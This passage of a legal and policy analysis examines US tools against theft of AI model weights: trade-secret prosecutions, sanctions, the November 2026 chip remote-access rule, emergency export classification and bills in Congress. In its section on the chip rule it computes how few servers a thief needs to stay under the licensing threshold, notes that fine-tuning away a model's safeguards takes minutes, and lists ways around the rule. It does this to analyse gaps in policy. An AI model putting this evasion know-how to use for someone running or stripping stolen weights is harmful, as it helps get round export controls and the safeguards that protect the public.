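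A leak weakens both sides' claims. Someone who posts stolen weights has a weaker claim than Bernstein, who was publishing his own work. The government's claim weakens with every download, because under the test in Junger's case it would have to show that keeping the file off American websites materially reduces the danger, even though anyone can get the same file from a torrent. It could reply that most people never look beyond the large websites and that every obstacle reduces the number of users, but that reply would be less convincing after a month than on the first day.

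Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections even before the courts settle the question. Courts have already defined these protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. The law must also give officials clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.

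Supporters of the functional view could object that these protections are unnecessary for something that is not speech, and that they would slow the government down when it most needs to act quickly. But BIS could still order an American host to block a leaked file immediately, for a fixed period of perhaps two weeks, and ask a judge to extend the order before it expired. Currently, by contrast, ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual route of judicial review, and Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic set no deadline for lifting the restriction and no standard for granting a licence. If BIS sent a similar letter to a website about a leaked file, the website could raise the same objections that persuaded the Ninth Circuit panel in 1999.

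## Prosecution and sanctions after a theft: the Google and Trenchant cases

Export law may not apply to someone who steals EAR99 weights, but other federal laws punish the theft itself. In each of two recent cases, the FBI investigated, the Justice Department prosecuted an insider, and the State and Treasury Departments later sanctioned foreign companies connected with the theft.

Linwei Ding copied designs for Google's AI computing systems. Peter Williams sold hacking tools from Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris, to a Russian broker. Neither man took model weights, but Williams's case is the closer precedent for the theft of a dangerous model, because he sold working software that the buyer could use or resell.

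### Trade-secret charges

A trade secret is information that has value because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Closed weights fit that description well. Section 1832 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but the owner, knowing or intending that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years for each count. Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must prove that the thief knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent it controls.

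Neither offence depends on where the file went or whether sending it there required a licence, so both can apply to the theft of EAR99 weights.

The charge fits leaks less well. A thief who posts weights for free, out of conviction, could argue that he did not mean to benefit anyone economically. Once the weights are public, they may also no longer count as secret, which would make it hard to charge people who download them later.

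### Linwei Ding and Google's computing systems

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them. A competitor could have used the pages to build a better data centre, but would still have needed chips, engineers and a training run to produce a model.

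Around June 2022, while working at Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), Ding avoided notice by pasting material from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. In early December 2023 Google detected a separate upload and questioned him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. He then downloaded the files from his earlier uploads to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning. Google found those uploads on 29 December, after learning that he had appeared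 at an investor event in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, eight days after that discovery and one day before his one-way flight to Beijing. Investigators were able to reach the stolen copies because the computer was in California and the cloud account belonged to an American company. A warrant would have been of little use if Ding had already taken the computer to China.

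A grand jury charged him on 5 March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, and Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported his arrest the next day. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a government talent programme and his plans to help two state-controlled organisations. But the judge saw no sign that Ding's colleagues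 in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors could have the same difficulty with anyone who steals weights for a private Chinese company, even if the model might be very useful to the state.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Chhabria also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives as $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing.

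### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before he became Trenchant's general manager, according to Lawfare. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight components of hacking tools that the company sold only to the US government and selected allies.

Williams's buyer was Operation Zero, a St Petersburg broker that resells such tools and advertises that its customers include the Russian government. He signed contracts under which the broker would pay him for each component and make further payments for technical support. He sent the components in encrypted form and received payment in cryptocurrency.

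Trenchant learned in October 2024 that an unauthorised broker had one of its products. It put Williams himself in charge of the internal investigation, and he kept stealing into 2025. A developer that loses weights to a senior insider could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to bring in outside investigators early.

Williams left the company in August 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) and pleaded guilty on 29 October to two counts of trade-secret theft. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, cryptocurrency and luxury goods. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

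The Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies on the day of the sentencing. It explained its reasons in the press release *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government Cyber Tools*. By then Operation Zero had sold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions could make further sales harder to finance, but they gave the United States no way to recover or disable the tools.

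### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

On the same day, the State Department used a second law, the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), against Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. This was the Act's first use, more than three years after it became law on 5 January 2023.

The Act requires the President to report to Congress at least once a year on foreign persons who have knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must pose or contribute to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The President must impose at least five of twelve listed measures on each company he names. He must also freeze the property of each individual he names and bar that person from entering the United States. He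 can waive the sanctions in the national interest if he notifies Congress within 15 days.

This law could reach a foreign company that buys EAR99 weights from a thief, even if the purchase doesn't violate the EAR, because the company has benefited from the theft. The Act's definition of "knowingly" includes cases where the company should have known. The Act also covers those who gave significant financial or technical support to the theft.

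The State Department used the Act again on 19 October 2026, against Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture-capital firm. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed funding in return for a stake, and Ding had cited his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied to the firm's start-up programme. Sanctioning the investors as well as the start-up could make other funds more careful about backing a founder who offers a former employer's technology.

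EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reports that a limited authorisation allows certain transactions to wind down existing business until 19 January 2027. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions.

The Act covers only thefts on or after 5 January 2023, so it excludes the files Ding uploaded in 2022 but not his later uploads. It expires on 5 January 2030 unless Congress renews it.

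### How long each step took

| Step | Ding | Williams |
|---|---|---|
| First theft | May 2022 | 2022 |
| Owner learns of a theft | 29 December 2023, about 19 months later | October 2024, roughly two to three years later |
| Arrest or charges | Arrest on 6 March 2024, 68 days after discovery | Charges in October 2025, about a year after discovery |
| Sanctions on foreign companies | 19 October 2026, 1,025 days after discovery | 24 February 2026, about 16 months after discovery |

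Much of the delay came before the government knew of the thefts, because both men had legitimate access to the material they took. But the sanctions were slow even after discovery. The government imposed them on the day of sentencing in the Williams case and 48 days after sentencing in Ding's. No law required it to wait, since neither the Treasury's cyber sanctions nor the 2022 Act depends on a conviction. It may have waited to protect the criminal cases, or because a guilty plea or verdict made its accusations easier to defend.

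After a theft of weights, officials would have to decide whether to impose sanctions before the criminal case ends. Early sanctions could alert a suspect, who might then destroy evidence or avoid arrest, but waiting until sentencing could give a foreign buyer more than a year to use the model.

### The part BIS played

Neither man faced an export charge, and the Justice Department credited the FBI with both investigations. BIS may still have helped with Ding's case. When the Justice Department announced his arrest, it mentioned the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which it runs jointly with Commerce, but it did not describe any specific contribution by BIS.

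Trade-secret charges were simpler to prove than export charges. Ding had copied files to his own account and computer, and prosecutors did not have to show that anything had left the country or what licence it would have needed. Williams had clearly sent software to Russia, so an export charge looks more plausible in his case. But it would have depended on the classification of each component or on what he knew about its users, and the theft counts already carried up to 20 years in prison.

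BIS could also have added the foreign companies to the Entity List, because that is one of the twelve measures in the 2022 Act. The State Department instead chose five other measures for Operation Zero and the Emirati affiliate, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026): a freeze on property and bans on large American loans, foreign-exchange dealings, bank transfers and American investment. The Treasury notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) lists the same five measures against both MiraclePlus funds and a related partnership.

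### Blocking sanctions compared with an Entity listing

The Treasury's main tool is a blocking sanction, which freezes a person's property and bars Americans from dealing with him.

| Question | Treasury blocking sanction | Entity listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey? | Americans everywhere, and anyone acting in or through the United States | Anyone, anywhere, who supplies the listed party with items subject to the EAR |
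| What happens to property? | Americans must freeze any they hold and report it to the Treasury | Nothing |
| What does the target lose? | Nearly all business with Americans, including payments and services | Items subject to the EAR, unless BIS grants a licence |
| What about subsidiaries? | The freeze covers any company that blocked persons own 50 per cent or more of | BIS must name each one during the suspension of its Affiliates Rule |
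| Who decides? | The Treasury, after consulting State and Justice | A majority of an interagency committee |

The difference between an Entity listing and a blocking sanction matters most for an American cloud company. An Entity listing does not clearly stop the company from running a model for a listed customer, because BIS has historically not treated remote use as an export. A blocking sanction covers services, so the company would have to stop running the model and freeze the customer's account, including the stolen file. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on a company that did not know it was serving a sanctioned customer.

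An Entity listing reaches further than Treasury sanctions in one respect, so the two measures work best together. A Malaysian dealer who sells American servers to the thief, with no American bank or company involved, may be outside the Treasury's direct prohibition but still needs a licence from BIS. The Treasury can threaten to sanction the dealer too, but imposing those sanctions takes a further decision.

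Officials could impose either type of sanction within a day if they already had a name and enough evidence. A standing executive order lets the Treasury designate targets for cyber sanctions without advance notice, since a target that was warned could move its money at once. Sanctions under the 2022 Act also require a report to Congress, but the President can report more than once a year.

A developer that wanted to pay a blocked thief to return or delete the weights would need the Treasury's permission first.

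### The informational-materials exemption

The Treasury's blocking powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not authorize the President to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds.

Courts have taken the exception seriously in disputes over software. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Commerce Department's ban on new downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Commerce had relied on the emergency law, and the judge found that the ban probably restricted informational materials indirectly, because users shared videos and messages through the app.

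A thief's lawyer could argue that a weights file is information in digital form. The government could answer that the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, while people obtain weights to run them. No court has decided the question.

The statute's exemption also excludes certain exports that are "otherwise controlled" under export law. The government would have had a strong argument that this exclusion covered weights above the old 4E091 threshold. Its argument is weaker for EAR99 weights, which can be exported to most destinations without a licence. The Treasury's rules for several sanctions programmes go further and deny the exemption to exports of software subject to the EAR. Those rules would help the government restrict unpublished weights if they count as software, but not a leaked file that has become published.

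Even if weights are informational materials, the Treasury could freeze the thief's bank accounts and stop Americans from renting him chips, because those measures do not regulate the file itself. The exemption would matter more if the Treasury tried to stop an American from downloading the weights from a sanctioned seller. Blocking under the 2022 Act is probably limited in the same way, because it uses the same emergency powers. BIS could face a similar objection if it required a licence to send the file to a listed company, because section 4813 of ECRA generally does not let BIS control exports that the emergency law's exceptions protect.

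## Denying a thief the chips: the November 2026 remote-access rule

A shortage of suitable chips can stop a thief from running a stolen model, while freezing the thief's bank account does not. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after weights become public, "but only at the right chokepoints."

Advanced chips are an obvious target for controls. Nobody can copy a chip like a file, a large model needs several of them, and American companies design most of the best ones. On 19 November 2026, in the same rule that removed 4E091, BIS extended its controls on the chips that Chinese companies buy to cover those they rent abroad.

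### Buying chips and renting them

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The requirement applies wherever the recipient is located, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear. For example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not lawfully obtain even one server of such chips without this licence.

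The subsidiary could still rent thousands of the chips from a Malaysian data centre, because BIS has long held that remote computing is not an export.

BIS first tried to limit such rentals in May 2025, in its policy statement on chips used to train AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement's warning covered exporters who knew that a foreign cloud provider would train such a model for a company based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. It also covered cloud providers that used chips they already had for such training, and Americans who supported it.

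The statement would have been of limited help after a theft of weights. It covered training, but a thief already has a trained model and wants to run it. It also depended on knowledge of a military purpose, which a commercial cloud customer is unlikely to mention. The November 2026 rule, which came three years after the control on buying chips, has neither limit.

### What section 744.24 requires

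The new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The amount is significant if all the chips involved have a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop these companies from using this computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

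BIS did this by applying the licence requirement to the chips, without declaring that using a distant computer is an export. A change in how someone uses a chip within a foreign country can count as a transfer even if the chip never moves. For example, a data centre in Jakarta that bought its chips for local banks needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if the data centre bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. A foreign manufacturer cannot avoid the control by building the chips into its own server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

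Senders and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Indirect access counts, so a reseller between the data centre and a Chinese company does not remove the need for a licence. But the requirement depends on what the sender or data centre knows, so a well-hidden customer may escape it.

To apply the rule, operators need to know who the customer is but not which model the customer is running, so a thief cannot escape it by altering the stolen weights.

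BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal, so it could approve a rental on conditions. For example, it could require the operator to cut off the customer if investigators link the customer to a theft. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that shops and social networks show their users. An operator relying on this exemption would need a way to check that the customer does not also run a language model on the same chips.

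Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements contestable, so operators may dispute them. Section 744.24 would not stop a thief who had already rented chips from such a data centre from using them during those 90 days.

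### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers there will divert them. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the sender reports the transactions. CyberScoop expects significantly more scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

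The 12,000,000 threshold does not apply to this requirement. A front company in Kuala Lumpur that bought a single server of advanced chips for a thief would need a licence, and so would the local dealer who sold it. This requirement is therefore the stricter of the two controls for a thief who wants to run just a few copies, but only in these five countries and if he has to buy the hardware.

The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip supplies.

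### The threshold in chips

Nvidia's H100 and H200, two widely used data-centre chips, can each perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Under the measure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), each has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

Dividing 12,000,000 by the more exact figure of 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide 757 of these chips without exceeding the threshold. Operators usually install them in servers of eight, so 94 full servers are below the threshold and 95 are above it.

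The H100 and H200 are equally fast but differ in memory, which determines how many chips a holder needs to load a stolen model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an H200 has 141, so an eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes with H100s or 1,128 with H200s. The table shows how many servers it takes to hold the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | H100 servers | H200 servers | Share of the threshold, using H200s |
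|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 | 2 | 2.1% |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 2 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 500 GB | 1 | 1 | 1.1% |

With the weights stored at eight bits each, one H200 server has 128 gigabytes left for the temporary data each conversation needs. That is enough for a modest number of users, and a second server would leave plenty of room. A Chinese company that had stolen the weights could rent one or two servers in London or Dubai, and the operator would need no licence under section 744.24 unless its rentals to other Chinese customers brought the total above the threshold.

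### Running, serving and training below the threshold

The same company could run the model for far more than private use. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or two trillion for this model. If 757 chips ran at a tenth of their maximum speed, a rough allowance for the time spent fetching weights from memory, they would produce about 75,000 tokens per second. That is 6.5 billion a day, enough for 6.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the same chips could produce several times as many tokens with such a model.

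For a business, this is still a fairly small service. If each customer had AI agents writing software all day and used a million tokens, 6.5 billion tokens would serve 6,500 customers. A company hoping to use a stolen model to win away the developer's customers worldwide would need many times more chips.

The threshold restricts training more severely. If the chips work with 16-bit numbers and run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, as in the earlier calculation for 4E091, chips with a combined TPP of 12,000,000 perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, training the stolen model on another trillion tokens, which requires 6 × 10^24 operations, would take about 231 days, and training a new model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

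Removing the model's safeguards takes far less computing. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for this purpose, would take 6 × 10^20 operations, or about 33 minutes on the same chips. With fewer chips, it would still take only days. The rule can therefore slow a company that wants to improve a stolen model or sell it at scale, but it does little to stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards and run a few copies.

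### Ways around the rule

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" data centres, which are connected to share resources and work as a unit, so a customer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work well for running a model, because each copy can answer questions independently, but badly for training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key issues for public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

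A company in China may also have enough advanced chips at home. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed case-by-case licences for Chinese buyers of chips in the H200's class. Eight H200s lawfully exported to China under this policy can hold a copy of the model. Chinese-made chips like those Zhipu uses can also hold one. BIS has issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, but a Chinese company with no American business has little reason to heed it.

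Smugglers can supply any chips the thief still needs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the grey market in chips is growing faster than the rules meant to contain it. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just one server delivered, while a smuggler who supplies a large training centre has to move thousands of chips. Even at that larger scale, the Megaspeed inquiry lasted about two years or more before BIS listed the company.

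Many possible holders are outside section 744.24. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a criminal gang in Romania could rent 10,000 chips in Paris without triggering it. A Chinese company could also rent through a partner abroad that it does not own. The operator would be breaking the rule if it knew the computing power was for the Chinese company, but the proxies and resellers in the distillation campaigns show how hard that can be to detect.

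The section also seems not to cover chips that have never left the United States, because renting them out in Virginia involves no export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. This gap matters less than the others, because BIS can impose requirements on an American data centre by letter.

Finally, TPP measures speed, but a patient holder of the weights mainly needs memory. A group of ordinary computers with enough combined memory could slowly run a compressed copy of the model without any chip that meets the definition of an advanced one. This would be too slow for a commercial service, but someone who wanted detailed help with a single project could wait.

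### When the scale of use matters

The main reply to these objections is that some harms depend on how much the holder can use the model. BIS's reasons for the rule include "coordinated cyber-espionage", disinformation and more effective weapons of mass destruction. A government that wants to read an entire population's messages, or run thousands of false identities that argue with people online, has to run the model a great many times every day, so limiting its chips directly limits the harm it can do. The same is true of a company that wants to use a stolen model as a large staff of AI researchers.

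The reply is much weaker for weapons of mass destruction. A group that wants a model to help it make a pathogen may need only a few thousand good answers, which one server could produce in a day. Hacking falls between the two. A search for flaws across millions of computers would benefit from many chips, while an attack on one power company might need very few. The attacks on about 30 organisations that Anthropic reported in November 2025 would probably have stayed well below the threshold.

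BIS could respond by lowering the threshold. At 250,000 TPP, a data centre would need a licence to give Chinese companies remote access to more than 15 H200s. Operators would then have to investigate far more small customers, most of them unconnected to any theft, and a thief with one server would still be below the limit. If BIS knew who held the weights, it could instead write to the largest cloud companies and require a licence for any computing power they provided to that holder. But it would need a legal basis for treating the rental of chips already in place as a transfer.

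Analysts also disagree about how long chips will remain a useful chokepoint. Chatham House argues that developers are learning to do more with less computing and that people will find ways around any single point of control. It suggests combining several measures, including limits on computing power for training and controls on access to finished models. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

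Schiffer's argument is about competition between countries, and a measure that cannot decide that competition may still be worthwhile after a theft. A stolen model loses value as developers release better ones, so a delay of several months can remove much of the thief's advantage. Zhipu matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability in about five months, less than the 231 days a thief at the threshold would need to train his copy on another trillion tokens.

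## Faster or wider powers: emergency classification and bills in Congress

Limits on chips leave the stolen file itself uncontrolled, because unpublished weights are probably EAR99. BIS could change that without Congress by using the 0Y521 series, a set of temporary codes it has had since 2012 for quickly adding unlisted items to the Commerce Control List. Several bills in Congress would add new powers, but most apply to the developer, not the person who holds the copy.

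### How the 0Y521 series works

According to the law firm Akin Gump's note *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), the 0 in the code 0Y521 is the List's miscellaneous category. The Y stands for a letter that gives the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. The 5 marks a control that the United States imposes alone.

To use the series, the Commerce Department must determine that an item warrants control, either because it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The State and Defense Departments, and other agencies where appropriate, must agree. BIS then publishes the entry, which can take effect the same day because ECRA exempts it from advance notice and comment.

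Exporters need a licence to send a listed item anywhere except Canada. BIS decides applications case by case, and the only licence exception is a narrow one for US government agencies.

An entry lasts one year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to the relevant international body. This is usually the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries, including Russia, that coordinates controls on weapons and dual-use goods. BIS can extend the entry beyond three years only if the Under Secretary in charge of BIS finds that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS neither extends the entry nor gives the item a permanent code, the item becomes EAR99.

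### The 2020 control on geospatial software

In January 2020 BIS used the series to control software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. Akin Gump called this the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

The definition was narrow. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program had to do four things:

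1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. Adjust the examples to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train a deep convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

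A program that lacked even one of these features was outside the control, so a tool that worked only through typed commands would not have needed a licence. The entry covered only software, not the technology for developing it. It seems not to have covered the weights of a trained network if someone exported them without the program.

An assistant secretary signed the rule on 17 December 2019, and it took effect 20 days later, on 6 January. BIS accepted public comments until March, while the control was in force. The agencies' work before the signing may have taken much longer. Akin Gump explains that officials usually find candidates for the series when a company asks for a formal ruling on how to classify a product, so they already have a technical description. After a theft, they might have to get one from the developer.

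BIS extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022, the second time until 6 January 2023. It had sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement on time, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which lists all items in the series, still showed the January 2023 date two years after it had passed, so the software has probably become EAR99. The same list includes an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, whose date passed in November 2016, so an item's presence on the list does not prove that BIS still controls it.

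### Wording an entry for stolen weights

A note to the list requires each description to match an item "by model number or a broader descriptor", so BIS could name the stolen model. It might describe the item as that model's parameters, including any fine-tuned, compressed or lower-precision version. If the description didn't cover altered versions, a holder could argue that slightly altered weights were a different item.

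Naming the model would tell everyone, including the thief, that the government knew about the theft. BIS could avoid this by describing a class, such as all closed models trained with more than a certain number of operations, but that would also restrict developers whose models had not been stolen.

BIS would also have to choose between 0D521 (software) and 0E521 (technology). It classed weights as technology in 2025. If it did so again, the deemed-export rule would apply, and the developer's foreign engineers in the United States would need licences to work with the model, unless they were Canadian or permanent residents. Akin Gump pointed out in 2020 that a programmer on a work visa could need a licence to receive source code he or she had written.

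If BIS classified the weights as object-code software, that rule would not cover them. BIS would lose the use of the provision on hackers who use stolen keys, which covers only technology and source code, but sending the file abroad would still be an export. 0D521 therefore looks like the better choice after a theft from abroad, provided BIS could explain why it had changed its classification of weights.

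The wording could also help control altered models. Unlike EAR99 weights, weights on the 0Y521 list would count as controlled US content for every destination except Canada. A buyer who fine-tuned the stolen model would then have a weaker case for calling the result foreign.

### How soon it could apply, and to whom

No rule sets a minimum time for issuing an entry. The delay would come from getting the Commerce, State and Defense Departments to agree and from publishing the entry in the Federal Register. Commerce's listing of Fujian Jinhua, which also had to be published there, took effect five days after an official signed it. If State and Defense agreed within a day or two, BIS could probably have an entry in force within a week. It could save more time by settling the standard wording with them before any theft, so that officials only had to add the model's name.

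A letter is faster, but it binds only the company that receives it, while an entry would apply to anyone who exported or reexported the named weights, or transferred them within a foreign country. The broker in Romania would need a licence to sell a copy to an ordinary company in Brazil, which he does not need for an EAR99 file. If he sold it without one, General Prohibition 10 would apply to a cloud company that knowingly stored that copy. The entry would also give public notice of the control to hosts that investigators did not know about.

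Like any control imposed after a theft, the entry would not cover the original copying or stop the thief from running the model. A smaller gap is that someone could send a copy to a server in Canada without a licence, though they would need one to send it on to another foreign country. The series is also limited to items subject to the EAR, so it would probably not cover weights that a thief had posted for anyone to download.

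BIS would also have to justify the entry. It could easily argue that a model with exceptional hacking ability provides a military or intelligence advantage. That argument would be weaker if a Chinese developer had already published an equally capable model, but BIS could then cite foreign policy reasons instead. The time limit should be a minor problem, because a stolen model will probably have lost most of its value within three years.

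### Using the series before a theft

In its note on the June 2026 letter, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a 0Y521 control for AI models once it had identified the technical features that worried it. Developers would then all know which models concerned the government. The firm was writing about how to regulate working models, but the idea would also help with theft. If an entry covered a model's weights before someone stole them, copying them to almost any foreign server would be a violation from the start, as it would have been under 4E091.

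This would burden developers more than 4E091 did. The 2025 rule had an exception for secure data centres abroad and let many foreign employees keep working with the weights. A 0Y521 entry has neither, so a developer that serves European customers from Ireland would need a licence to put the weights there. BIS could write new exceptions, but that would recreate much of the rule it withdrew. BIS does not appear to have taken up Mayer Brown's suggestion.

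### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) would extend BIS's own powers more than any other bill now in Congress. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate sent it to its Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

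The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, would add remote access to the activities that ECRA lets Commerce control, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use, through a network, of an item subject to US jurisdiction from a location other than the item's own. The Secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers both negligent and deliberate access, but the bill does not lower the intent standard for criminal cases.

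Under the bill, if investigators found a customer in Singapore using stolen weights on a server in Virginia, BIS would no longer have to argue that this use is an export. The bill would also extend the power behind "is informed" letters to remote access, so BIS could write to the host the same day and require a licence for any further use by the customer.

Because chips are also items, Commerce could control a foreign customer's use of advanced chips inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not seem to cover. This control would still work after a leak, because the chips remain subject to the EAR even if the weights are published.

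A thief who runs the stolen model on a machine in his own office is not using it remotely, so the bill would not affect him. If he offered the model to customers over the internet, their use could meet the definition even if the server was abroad, but BIS would have little power over a foreign host with no American business. The bill does not require anyone to report a theft, and it creates no separate emergency procedure. Commerce must keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations but does not need their approval.

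### The ENFORCE Act

Members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act in the House in May 2024. It would have given BIS express authority to require licences for exporting AI systems that could threaten national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

BIS issued 4E091 in the same month under its existing powers, so it evidently did not think it needed the Act to control weights. A clear statement from Congress would have made such a control harder to challenge in court, but it would have done little about a theft already discovered, because the main problem then is reaching the person who has the file.

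### The late-2026 bills on frontier AI

The bills from the second half of 2026 would regulate the companies that build the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

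| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July; since revised | Testing by independent organisations; power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; safety standards; emergency orders to halt |
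| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July | Orders to limit, suspend or shut down a model |

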